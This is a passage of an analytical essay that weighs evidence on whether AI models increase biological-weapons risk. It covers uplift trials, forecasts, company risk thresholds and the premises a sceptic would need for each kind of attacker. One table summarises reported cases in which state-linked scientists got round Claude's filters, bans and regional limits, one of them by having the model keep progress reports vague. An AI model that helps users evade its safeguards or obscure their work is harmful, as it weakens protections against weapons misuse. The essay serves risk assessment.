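| Completing the core sequence, from the raw counts | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Completing the core sequence, from the pooled model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
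| Succeeding at a typical task of this kind, from the pooled model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The claim that LLMs gave roughly a 1.4-fold improvement comes from the last row. Under the model, the probability of some improvement is 85.5%. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the estimate is for single tasks, so it does not mean that LLMs made novices 1.4 times as likely to produce a virus. A sceptic who quotes only the first row and an alarmed author who quotes only the last both leave out information the reader needs.

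Other results also point to a modest benefit. The LLM group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group (P = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% for the LLM group and 62.5% for the other group (P = 0.025). That result falls below the usual 0.05 cut-off, but it is one of several comparisons, and it leaves out people who dropped out after the random assignment, which can make the groups less comparable. The researchers also broke the work into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the LLM group reached the step.

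An accurate summary might read: "In mid-2025, LLMs did not detectably change how many novices finished the core tasks, but the trial was too small to rule out a doubling. LLMs probably helped somewhat with individual steps." This is longer than "AI doesn't help novices", but cutting much of it would make it less accurate.

Even this describes the trial and not an attack. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and let people do them separately, so a real novice would face obstacles that the participants did not. But a real novice might also continue beyond eight weeks, or learn to use the models better than the LLM group did, four in ten of whom never uploaded an image to a model. Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote in a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate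 the real effect.

### What forecasters expected

Before anyone had seen the results, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. The median respondent expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the LLM group to complete the core sequence. The superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%.

The virologists expected 30% of beginners to succeed with the internet alone and 40% to succeed with an LLM. Both forecasts were far too high, and the first was more than four times the actual rate. The group was small, so this may be partly noise, but the trial surprised them about beginners as well as about LLMs. An author who writes that "the trial surprised the experts" should say what surprised them.

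Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This is fair evidence that the trial was good news but poor evidence that the danger is negligible, since the median was still two thirds of what it had been. The estimates covered accidents and every kind of attacker, and a trial of novices bears directly on only part of that risk.

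The same people's median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7% if a repeat found that 25% of the LLM group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group. But their median forecast for the LLM group's success rate was 7% in a repeat with 2026 models, rising to 11% by 2030.

### From novices to trained people and later models

Trained biologists might gain more or less than novices from the same model. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often can't recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. In one task the models frequently recommended the wrong materials, which a trained person would have been more likely to notice. But a trained person also has less to learn from the model. Only experiments on trained people can show which effect is larger, and no controlled trial of that kind in a physical laboratory seems to have been published.

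In a 2025 written test by Anthropic, people with PhD-level training in biology did nearly twice as well at planning the reconstruction of a virus with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. A written test doesn't prove what experts could do at the bench, just as it wouldn't for novices, but this result is some evidence against the idea that experts have nothing to gain.

CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". An author can cite this to show that a company's concerns extend to trained users. However, the words "could support" leave open what the scientists intended, and the report does not measure how much Claude helped them.

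The case for groups and states rests mostly on reasoning rather than experiments. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, argues that organised groups can turn information into practical ability more easily than a person alone because they can pool skills and equipment. States may gain less relative to what they can already do, but a small improvement to a large programme could matter more than a big improvement to a hopeless one. A ratio measured on novices therefore can't be used to infer either a large or a small benefit for these attackers.

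The result can't be carried over to later models either. The Active Site participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Righetti counted four new frontier models released during the trial. By December 2026, the models most participants used were more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

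### Reading "4.16 times as accurate"

Zhang and colleagues used models of roughly the same generation as those in Active Site's study and found a far larger effect. Their 57 novices worked on eight sets of difficult problems related to biosecurity and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Overall, novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

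People raising the alarm can overread this result as easily as sceptics can overread the Active Site trial. The interval is for an odds ratio, and the 4.16 appears to be one too. (The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.) After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053, and multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18%. The novices with LLMs were therefore about three and a half times as accurate, and they still got more than four fifths of the answers wrong.

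For six of the eight sets, the figure also rests on only ten of the 57 participants. These ten had no science background and did the written problems, switching between the two conditions from one task to the next. The other 47 did the coding and design tasks, usually one each.

Novices with LLMs beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use LLMs, so the finding compares novices who had AI and plenty of time with experts who had neither.

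Novices did not gain on one set, a long virology design exercise. Those with LLMs scored 0.534 and those without scored 0.582, which is no real difference. The researchers suspect this is because they had given every participant the key scientific paper, so the LLM no longer had to find it. They had also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and the models sometimes refused to help. An author could not honestly cite this result alone as proof that LLMs are useless for serious virology, or omit it and say that novices gained on everything.

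Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with LLMs did not indicate any difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This is evidence that the safeguards of the time seldom hindered work on these problems. It is weaker evidence about explicit requests for help with a weapon, which the models might have treated differently, and no evidence about the safeguards of late 2026.

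Tripling a novice's accuracy on hard problems is still a large gain. Together with the Active Site trial, this result suggests that mid-2025 LLMs helped novices much more with answering questions than with doing laboratory work. Citing only one of the two studies gives a misleading picture of how much these models help novices.

### Ten beginners and seven agents

Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience to do a routine experiment on harmless bacteria. Three of the five with ChatGPT completed it on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. The success rate was three times as high with ChatGPT, but with so few people this is very weak evidence that ChatGPT helped. If it made no difference and four of the ten were going to succeed anyway, a random split would put at least three of those four in the ChatGPT group about 26% of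 the time.

The second attempts make even the simple counts uncertain. The paper reports that three of the five people without AI had succeeded after the second attempts, but it also reports one success on the first attempt and one on the second, which makes two. Experts also helped participants who got stuck. The researchers say the pilot was too small for statistical conclusions and present it mainly as practice in running such studies. An author can treat it the same way, and should not count it as a second trial that confirms or contradicts the first.

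Lee and colleagues at RAND studied whether an LLM agent could operate a biological design tool, the other technology in this debate, for a person who lacked the expertise. All seven agents could identify suitable tools for general functions, many scoring around 80%, but they did worse when the question described a realistic project. In two case studies, the agents could run the tools on simple test tasks, though most did so inconsistently. Giving them more biological detail did not reliably help.

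These results weaken the premise that design tools matter only to specialists. An author would need that premise to leave the tools out of an argument about novices. But the results don't show that a novice could get a dangerous design from an agent, because no novices took part, nobody made any of the designs, and the tasks covered only the early stages.

Some commercial models often refused the riskier questions, or a filter blocked them, so a low score can mean either that a model couldn't do the task or that safeguards stopped it. Active Site avoided this problem by using models without filters. An author comparing the two studies has to check the safeguards field before concluding anything about the models' ability.

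### Whether hands-on skill is still a barrier

People who doubt that AI can help novices much often point to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is learned by doing and hard to put into words. Chan and colleagues conclude that tacit knowledge and physical execution "remain substantial barriers". The main evidence for this is the Active Site trial, in which more than nine in ten participants failed the core sequence with or without AI, despite having a working laboratory and eight weeks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because it is easier to copy a movement than to follow a description of one. At Los Alamos, an earlier version of ChatGPT repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none.

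Other researchers think this barrier is overstated. In an analysis done after the Active Site trial and described by Chan and colleagues, they show that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from commercially made DNA. If the guidance is good enough, they argue, studies like Active Site's understate the risk. This is relevant evidence about newer models, but it doesn't show how many beginners could follow correct instructions.

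The detailed results of the Active Site trial give some support to each side. The researchers had expected novices to struggle with growing cells, because it depends on technique that people normally learn from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it without AI. Participants did much worse at assembling DNA, where fewer than one in five succeeded in either group. This was partly due to a lack of correct information, since the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. A better model could fix that even if the user's lab skills stayed the same.

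Machines may also take over some of the manual lab work. Chan and colleagues report an experiment in which an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA. Few lone novices own such a robot, but their access to one could change even if their skill does not.

An author who relies on the barrier should say which skill is missing, who lacks it and as of what date. The most defensible version is that in mid-2025, most beginners still failed at practical tasks that a project would require. This gives some support to the narrow claim but can't support the broad one, because trained biologists already have the skill, and groups and states can hire people who have it.

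### How conclusions expire

In December 2024, Peppin et al. posted a review of research on LLMs and biological design tools. They concluded that available studies suggested current models did not pose an immediate risk. They also judged much of the research immature or speculative, and asked for better tests of future models.

This was a reasonable reading of the evidence available at the time. Chan and colleagues summarise two early tests. OpenAI gave GPT-4 to some of 100 participants and found at most a mild, non-significant improvement in their accuracy on questions about creating a biological threat. RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without an LLM.

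The word "current" can mislead readers when a later author repeats the conclusion. In an essay from December 2026, "Peppin et al. found that current AI poses no immediate risk" seems to refer to the AI of 2026, which Peppin et al. had never seen. The essay could instead say "in December 2024, Peppin et al. concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk." The dated version also reminds readers that the review partly found a shortage of good evidence.

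Company assessments changed within months. In May 2025, Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 said the company could not rule out that the model might help with weapons enough to require stricter protections, known as ASL-3, and the company applied them. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology as a precaution, while saying it had no definitive proof that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies had lost confidence in the evidence that a novice couldn't make a weapon. That is a weaker claim than saying a novice now could, which neither company had shown, but it mattered for deciding which protections to use.

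By late 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2 (for chemical and biological). A model reaches CB-1, the lower threshold, if it could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". To reach CB-2, it would have to functionally replace rare expert talent, which Anthropic regards as the limiting factor in developing novel weapons.

Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and says the company released it with expanded biological safeguards. In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

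Both thresholds are easy to misread. Reaching CB-1 means that a model could help a person with some technical background, which is much weaker than enabling that person to succeed. It also doesn't conflict with the Active Site result, which came from older models and was compatible with a modest benefit.

A model can fall well short of CB-2, the level of replacing a rare specialist, and still save that specialist a good deal of time. This makes a result below CB-2 even easier to misread as reassurance about experts. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Citing only the CB-2 judgment in support of the broad claim omits this warning, which contradicts the claim.

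In its assessment of a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic separated possible attackers by what they could already do. It judged that the model gave limited help to people who otherwise lacked the ability, and said it was uncertain about people who already had expertise. An author could usefully make the same distinction.

The thresholds can change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among its changes. If one model fell short of CB-2 in June and another in September, they may have been judged against slightly different thresholds, so anyone comparing them should check the wording in force on each date.

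Whether a claim about a model is true can depend on the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The claim that "the latest Claude model can help with dangerous biology" might therefore be true of Mythos but mostly false of Fable.

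Newer laboratory trials would help a great deal, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of Active Site's trial with 2026 models by early December. One reason is the money and work required. Righetti put the trial's cost at $1.9 million and said that it took four people's dedicated work for more than a year. He recommends running such trials about every six months. Until someone runs a new one, an author writing about today's models has fairly good evidence that these models do better on written tests, company judgements that rest partly on unpublished work, and a laboratory result from the summer of 2025.

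## What it would take to show that AI-enabled biological threats are negligible

Uplift trials can't settle the broad claim, because it covers terrorists and government weapons scientists, who don't volunteer for trials. People can still defend the broad claim openly, without retreating to a narrower one. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, describes a full version of it, in which designing viruses is so hard that AI will add nothing to what the best humans can do, and producing the result would take too much top expertise even for a state. Kaelber, who works on AI-accelerated bioengineering, thinks this view makes people complacent. He also rejects the opposite view, that AI will invent a virus capable of ending civilisation.

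The first half of the sceptical view has a gap, because even if AI never surpasses the best virologists, it could bring less skilled people closer to their level. Anyone defending the broad claim therefore has to consider each kind of possible attacker separately.

### The premises for each kind of attacker

A serious attack needs somebody who wants to carry it out and is able to. The threat from AI also depends on how much it adds to that ability and how much harm the attack would do. A sceptic can try to show that any one of these is close to zero. The table sets out what that would mean for untrained lone wolves, trained insiders (people like Bruce Ivins, with scientific skill and legitimate access to a laboratory), organised groups and states.

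| Attacker | Intent | Ability | AI's contribution | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained lone wolves | Almost none want an epidemic enough to persist | Almost none could finish the practical work | Advice does not get them past the practical obstacles | Anything they made would hurt few people |
| Trained insiders | Almost none want to do it | Colleagues or police would stop those who tried | They already know what AI could tell them | The authorities would contain a release by one person |
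| Organised groups | No capable group wants an epidemic | Groups that try will keep failing | AI would not correct the mistakes that made them fail | An attack would stay local |
| States | Fear of retaliation, or of infecting their own people, deters them | Even state programmes lack the expertise | Their scientists already do as well as AI | Vaccines and drugs would limit the damage |

A sceptic needs at least one premise from each row, but not all sixteen. One is enough for a row if it is strong. For example, if no insider ever wants to attack, it doesn't matter how many could. The sceptic needs one for every row because showing that one kind of attacker poses less risk lowers the total by at most that attacker's share.

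How strong a premise has to be depends on what "negligible" means. Suppose it means fewer than ten expected deaths a year. If an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, the mean in Righetti's model, the yearly chance of one has to be below one in 250,000 for all four rows together. Even if "negligible" means fewer than 1,000 expected deaths a year, the chance has to be below one in 2,500. Showing that an attack is "unlikely" is therefore not nearly enough for a contagious disease, though it might be enough for a weapon that doesn't spread.

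Ability can also affect intent. Some people may not try because they expect to fail, so low intent in the past could partly reflect low ability. If AI makes success more likely, more people may try, as Righetti guessed. A sceptic who relies on low intent needs a reason to think it would stay low if the task became easier.

### The record of attempts

Biological attacks have been rare and have killed few people. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, part of a series based on interviews with biosecurity practitioners, Olvera counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Her other examples, all American, killed nobody, though the Rajneeshee cult made 751 people ill by contaminating salad bars in 1984.

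The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is probably the sceptics' best example. It had hundreds of millions of dollars, a trained virologist and its own laboratories. In the 1990s it attempted about ten biological attacks and failed every time, once because it had acquired a harmless vaccine strain by mistake. It did kill 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but with a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin.

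Other groups with money and recruits did no better. Harmouch (2026), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, reports that US forces who entered Afghanistan after the 11 September 2001 attacks found al-Qaeda laboratories for chemical and biological agents, but the group did not go on to carry out a biological attack. Islamic State once ruled more people than live in New York City and attracted about 40,000 recruits from abroad, but it managed to make only chlorine bombs and weak mustard gas.

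This record is good evidence that organised groups find biological weapons hard to make. It has no bearing on states, and it is weaker evidence about insiders, since an insider apparently carried out the one fatal attack on Olvera's list.

The historical record also can't show that the chance is as small as the broad claim requires. No terrorist attack caused an epidemic between 1970 and 2019, but even if the chance had been 6% every year, there would have been about a 5% chance of fifty years without one (0.94^50 = 0.045). The record alone therefore can't rule out a yearly chance of nearly 6%, about 15,000 times the one in 250,000 calculated above. Aum's failures have the same limitation. A group with a one-in-four chance of success at each attempt would fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time, and Aum's attempts were not independent, because the same people could repeat the same mistakes.

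Nobody believes the true figure was anything like 6%. To justify a much lower one, a sceptic has to explain why attacks fail or don't happen, and then argue that the explanation still holds once attackers have AI.

### Other weapons work better

Olvera's explanation starts with motive. Biological weapons are impractical because an attacker can't control when or where a virus spreads and can't vaccinate friends without giving the plan away. People who want to cause harm still weigh drawbacks and benefits, and for nearly any practical aim a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper, quicker and more predictable. In 2016 Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, shot and killed 49 people in a nightclub in Orlando, about ten times as many as died in the anthrax letter attacks, which investigators attributed to one of the country's leading anthrax researchers.

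She accepts that LLMs and design tools make parts of the work easier, but argues that AI also helps people plan bombings, chemical attacks and cyberattacks. In her view, if every option gets easier, an attacker has no new reason to choose biology.

Terrorists' use of AI so far fits this. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram uses AI in its combat and daily operations, and that none of the uses former members described involved weapons of mass destruction. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to lower the barriers to propaganda, recruitment and planning, but does not expect it to transform terrorism overnight.

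This sceptical argument covers the most kinds of attacker, since insiders, groups and states can all compare weapons. It works best for attackers with a limited aim, such as frightening a population or winning a war without losing their own cities, and badly for somebody who wants to kill as many people as possible and doesn't mind who they are. Even a government may accept the drawback that Olvera thinks should deter it. According to *Why bioweapons are impossible to avoid* (Esvelt, 2026), the Soviet Union developed a weaponised strain of smallpox while accepting that its use in war would probably harm Soviet citizens too.

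AI could also increase the number of successful biological attacks without changing which weapons attackers prefer. If AI doubled the chance of success for every kind of weapon, attackers would have no reason to change their choices, but the few who had already chosen biology would succeed twice as often. Olvera's argument is therefore a good reason to expect few biological attempts, but a weak reason to think that AI leaves the danger from those attempts unchanged.

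Olvera doesn't claim otherwise. She writes that AI does not "yet" significantly change the calculation, warns against complacency, and names developments that could change her view, including automated laboratories and economic upheaval that leaves more people with grievances.

### From information to a weapon

Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, puts more weight on ability. He relies on a 2005 study by the arms control researcher Milton Leitenberg, who wrote that a bioterrorist would have to obtain the right strain, handle, grow and store it properly, and then disperse it. Mauroni grants that an AI model without safeguards could help with the middle steps. He thinks obtaining the strain and dispersing it remain big obstacles, and complains that warnings about AI leave them out.

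Mauroni's typical attacker is a "disturbed, angry loner with a high school degree", who would have to manage all this without talking to anyone who might alert the police. He asks why such a person wouldn't just buy a rifle. The argument is persuasive for that attacker, and it fits the results of the Active Site trial.

The argument is weaker for more capable attackers. Mauroni asks the reader to assume that the loner "isn't Bruce Ivins", which excludes trained insiders without showing that they are harmless. A state can obtain strains and build delivery systems, as the Soviet Union did. Spreading the agent is also less of an obstacle with a contagious disease than with anthrax, because infected people pass it on.

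Leitenberg also faulted studies of bioterrorism for using spurious statistics and greatly exaggerating how feasible an attack was. Leitenberg's 2009 review essay quoted a 2008 warning from an American policy group that a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon in terrorists' hands was the "single greatest threat" to the nation. Eighteen years after that warning, terrorists have not carried out a mass-casualty biological attack. This is a fair reason to distrust confident predictions of disaster. But the people who exaggerated the threat in 2008 were not describing AI, so their mistake is only indirect evidence about the present.

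Brent and McKelvey think sceptics overrate hands-on skill as a barrier (*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, 2025). One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case is evidence that a determined person can sometimes learn difficult practical work. But making explosives is different from making a virus, and his choice of a bomb is what Olvera would predict.

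Kaelber's position falls between these. He thinks AI tools already let moderately skilled people change the properties of existing viruses, but that nobody can manufacture a virus without access to essential supplies. By his figures, about one in a thousand proteins designed to attach to a chosen target worked in 2022, and about half did by 2025. A team that once had to test hundreds of failed designs can now expect a success within a few tries. This matters a good deal to a small team with a laboratory, though little to a person without one, so it counts against the premise that AI adds nothing for insiders and groups.

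### How many insiders there are

Insiders are the hardest group to dismiss for lack of ability, because by definition they have some. A sceptic can argue that very few have everything they need, and could cite two experts' estimates, reported in Olvera, of how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes.

Michael Montague of the Quantum Biology Institute started with 400,000 to 700,000 people. He assumed that one in ten had the specialist knowledge, that one laboratory in ten had the right equipment, and that one person in a hundred could work there unsupervised for long enough. That left one in 10,000, or 40 to 70 people. Matt Sharkey of RAND made different assumptions and arrived at 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities alone. They disagreed mainly about how difficult one step was and whether anyone would notice a person using a laboratory at night.

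Only the first of Montague's cuts concerns knowledge. If AI gave that knowledge to everyone else in his starting group, the cuts for equipment and privacy would stay the same, and his estimate would rise tenfold, to between 400 and 700.

The following figures use Righetti's point values for biology PhDs (0.3 attempts a year per million capable people, with one in five releases causing an epidemic that kills 2.5 million).

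| Capable Americans (top of each range) | Attempts per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 70 (Montague) | 0.000021 | about 10 |
| 700 (Montague, if AI supplies the knowledge) | 0.00021 | about 100 |
| 10,000 (Sharkey, universities only) | 0.003 | 1,500 |

With Montague's figure, American insiders alone would use up the allowance of ten deaths a year, and with Sharkey's they would exceed it 150 times over before AI added anything. These results are rough, because the rate of attempts is so uncertain and the two experts did not have Righetti's model in mind. A sceptic who accepts Montague's count and the bottom of Righetti's range (0.03 per million) could estimate about one death a year, or ten with AI. So there is a serious case for the premise about insiders, but it depends on a head count on which two specialists differ by more than a hundredfold.

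### Moulange and the middle of the curve

In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Richard Moulange argued that AI helps people of intermediate ability most. In his view, complete beginners will mostly fail whatever help they get, and the best state programmes can already do terrible things. Trained individuals and moderately capable groups have some skill to build on and considerable room to improve. He compared them to software engineers, who get more out of AI coding tools than people who have never programmed.

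His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, described this as an S-shaped curve, with skill along the bottom and the chance of success up the side. Help moves a person to the right, which raises their chance of success most where the curve is steepest. The invented example below uses a standard S-curve (the logistic function) and moves everyone the same distance to the right.

| Attacker | Chance of success without AI | Chance with AI | Gain |
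|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.7% | 1.8% | about 1 percentage point |
| Trained person or middling group | 50% | 73% | 23 percentage points |
| Leading state programme | 99.3% | 99.8% | under half a point |

The example concerns gains per attacker. There are far more beginners, so they might still add more to the total risk, as Amodei fears. Either way, a large gain for anyone in the middle row would refute the broad claim, provided that some of those people wanted to attack.

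The curve also depends on the task. Wiblin pointed out that for a weapon nobody has made, even a leading state programme would be somewhere in the middle of the curve and could gain a lot from AI. The premise that states already do as well as AI therefore holds at best for weapons they already know how to make.

The evidence for Moulange's view is stronger for individuals than for groups. He cited written tests in which Anthropic's later models helped people with PhDs more than earlier models had. He had no such data for groups, because terrorists are unlikely to agree to a randomised trial. He noted that an AI could now help an attacker avoid some of the publicly known mistakes, such as using a vaccine strain. This makes Aum's failures weaker evidence that future attackers would fail, though the point doesn't apply to mistakes of practical skill.

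Moulange said that intent is low but not zero. He mentioned that Jeff Alstott, formerly of RAND, had told a Senate committee about classified evidence that some actors want to use biological weapons strategically. Outsiders can't examine that evidence, so it should change their views somewhat, but not by much. Moulange also put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1% to 2%, citing a similar figure from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, though the panel forecast a different year and a broader category.

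### Whether states are deterred

Abhishaike Mahajan, who interviewed many biosecurity specialists for an essay, gives two reasons not to fear states. Most states have "too much to lose" by violating the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. And a government willing to break it would prefer chemical or nuclear weapons, which are easier to use and control. American history gives the second reason some support. President Nixon ended the country's biological weapons programme in 1969, after nearly three decades, when the United States already had a large nuclear arsenal.

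*The Lucretius Problem of Biosecurity*, a reply by oliviahelens, disputes both reasons. Soviet leaders began planning a huge expansion of their programme in 1971, signed the convention the next year and went ahead anyway. At its peak the programme employed more than 60,000 people. The convention has no enforcement body and no real means of verification. On the preference for other weapons, oliviahelens argues that a disease is hard to trace to its source, so a government could use one in a conflict short of open war, where a nuclear weapon would be useless. Mahajan concedes that deniability is valuable.

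The reply then turns to the present. It summarises the US State Department's 2025 report on arms control, which found that Russia and North Korea maintain offensive biological weapons programmes and raised concerns about Iran and China. For the first time, the report also warned that China could use publicly available AI tools in work related to biological weapons. (Moulange grouped Iran with Russia and North Korea as countries that had actively pursued such weapons, which is a stronger statement than the one in this summary.)

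A sceptic may reasonably ask for more than a government's word, because official accusations can be wrong. At a conference on the convention in 2001, the United States accused five countries, including Iraq, of running covert programmes, but after invading Iraq in 2003 it found no active programme there. The evidence for the Soviet programme doesn't depend on the State Department, though, and that programme alone refutes the premise that a treaty, or the fear of infecting one's own people, stops every state.

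All this concerns intent and ability, but the broad claim is about AI's contribution. Mauroni offers a better premise for it, which is that states could do well enough with agents they have known for decades, and that an ordinary strain would be harder to trace than an engineered one. If so, the danger from states may be large without AI adding much to it. Moulange replies that not every state is already as capable as it could be. The State Department has credited North Korea with more abilities over the years, which suggests that its programme still had room to improve. Moulange also expects engineers to be able to make pathogens worse than any in nature. Neither argument measures what AI would add, and there is very little public evidence on that.

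Evidence about harm is similarly lacking. Mahajan expects AI to help design treatments as much as weapons. The reply is that an attacker can spend years preparing while defenders have to respond as people are dying, and that defence costs more. Biologists assembled a virus in 2017 for about $100,000, while a new vaccine or antiviral costs billions. Esvelt adds that defences that work against natural evolution will fail against a competent attacker who can see them and design around them. Kaelber is more hopeful, at least for the near term, because he thinks the main defence is the ability to counter pandemics of viruses we already know.

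Esvelt's newest evidence is his weakest. In the autumn of 2026 a researcher at a plague institute in Irkutsk died, and Russian authorities reportedly responded with quarantines and security agents. Esvelt infers a "nontrivial chance" that an engineered agent was responsible, but he also lists inaccurate reporting and major safety failures as possible explanations. Nothing in the episode involves AI, so an author arguing about AI-enabled threats can leave it out.

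### The scientists who used Claude

Mauroni asks why Russia, China, North Korea or Iran would use an AI model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) contains part of an answer. It describes five cases in which people used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions.

| Case | Who used Claude | Institutional link | What happened |
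|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Virologists, through a platform that served dozens of life scientists | A state-sponsored grant for virus research at a military institute | Anthropic's filter blocked the grant application. After a ban the platform's operator returned within days, and Claude later helped edit the research write-ups |
| 2 | One researcher studying bird flu, over several weeks | A credible research setting that Anthropic does not identify | The filters confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help |
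| 3 | One customer of a reseller | A state-associated infectious disease laboratory | Claude drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
| 4 | One researcher working on venoms, with medical aims | A state-supported research programme | The work went largely unhindered until Anthropic banned the account for evading regional limits |
| 5 | One researcher redesigning toxins | A national research programme | The researcher told Claude to keep descriptions vague in progress reports |

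All five cases involve working scientists. Anthropic describes none of them as a terrorist or a lone wolf, and says it does not assert that they intended harm. It presents the cases as evidence that researchers linked to "state actors of concern" routinely evade its controls to do work with both peaceful and military uses, not as evidence that an attack is near.

Some of the coverage claimed more than Anthropic did. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that researchers had used the models to develop such weapons. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quoted Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who had reviewed the findings before publication and called them "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons work. Weber may be right about some of them,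 but he assumes a purpose that Anthropic leaves open.

The evasion itself is ambiguous, because Anthropic does not offer Claude in the regions concerned and any scientist there, even one working on vaccines, has to get round its controls to use it. In 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, the company found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. But a scientist's good faith doesn't establish what a programme is for. Anthropic points out that most of the researchers in the Soviet programme believed their work was basic or defensive.

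The cases do undermine the premise that state-linked scientists have no use for AI. These scientists went to some trouble to get its help, which ranged from clerical tasks to drafting a whole research plan. But the cases are not evidence that lone wolves are harmless. Anthropic chose these cases as notable examples of what it had detected, and a loner whose requests a filter blocked might never have become a case study.

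### Whether anyone supplies all the premises

The next table compares what the three sceptics offer for each kind of attacker.

| Author | Untrained lone wolves | Trained insiders | Organised groups | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olvera | Argues that other weapons serve them better and that the work is hard | Gives estimates from dozens of people to thousands | Applies the argument about other weapons | Applies the argument about other weapons, without discussing actual programmes |
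| Mauroni | Argues that they could not do it and would not choose to | Excludes them by assumption | Challenges the reader to name one | Argues that they don't need AI |
| Mahajan | Argues that they could not get the production work done without someone noticing | Does not treat them separately | Regards a well-funded group as a real danger | Argues that a treaty and better weapons deter them |

None of them fills every row, and Olvera and Mahajan don't try to. Olvera limits her conclusion to the present, and Mahajan fears a terrorist organisation that builds its own laboratory. Mauroni comes closest to the broad claim. He calls the danger a "remote chance" and would rather spend the money on natural pandemics, but that preference reflects his priorities as much as his view of the size of the risk.

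He poses a challenge about groups but doesn't make an argument. Al-Qaeda is a possible answer, but the laboratories Harmouch describes date from 2001 and are better evidence of what the group wanted then than of what it wants or can do now. If nobody could name a group today, that would be reassuring only while it remained true, but Aum carried out its biological attacks before most of the outside world had paid it much attention.

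The weakest premises concern insiders and what AI adds for states. Ivins is probably a counterexample to the claim that no insider with the skill has the motive, and the alternative claim, that too few people have the means, depends on a disputed count of those people. For states, the Soviet programme disproves the most general claims about deterrence, and there is little evidence for or against the claim that AI adds nothing. A sceptic can defend the statement "I have seen no public evidence that AI has made a state's biological weapons more dangerous", but it is much weaker than the claim that AI has not done so.

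Someone who still defends the broad claim could state in advance what evidence would count against it. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* does this for the opposite view by making nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major terrorist attack using AI might happen. A sceptic's list might include a controlled trial in which AI greatly improved trained biologists' laboratory work, or the arrest of a group that had used AI to complete a step at which Aum failed.

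## Why readers take away a broader conclusion than the author argued

An author can argue only for the narrow claim, cite sound evidence, and still leave many readers believing the broad one. The invented passage below is a very short version of the essay "The AI bioweapon scare is over".

> The AI bioweapon scare is over
>
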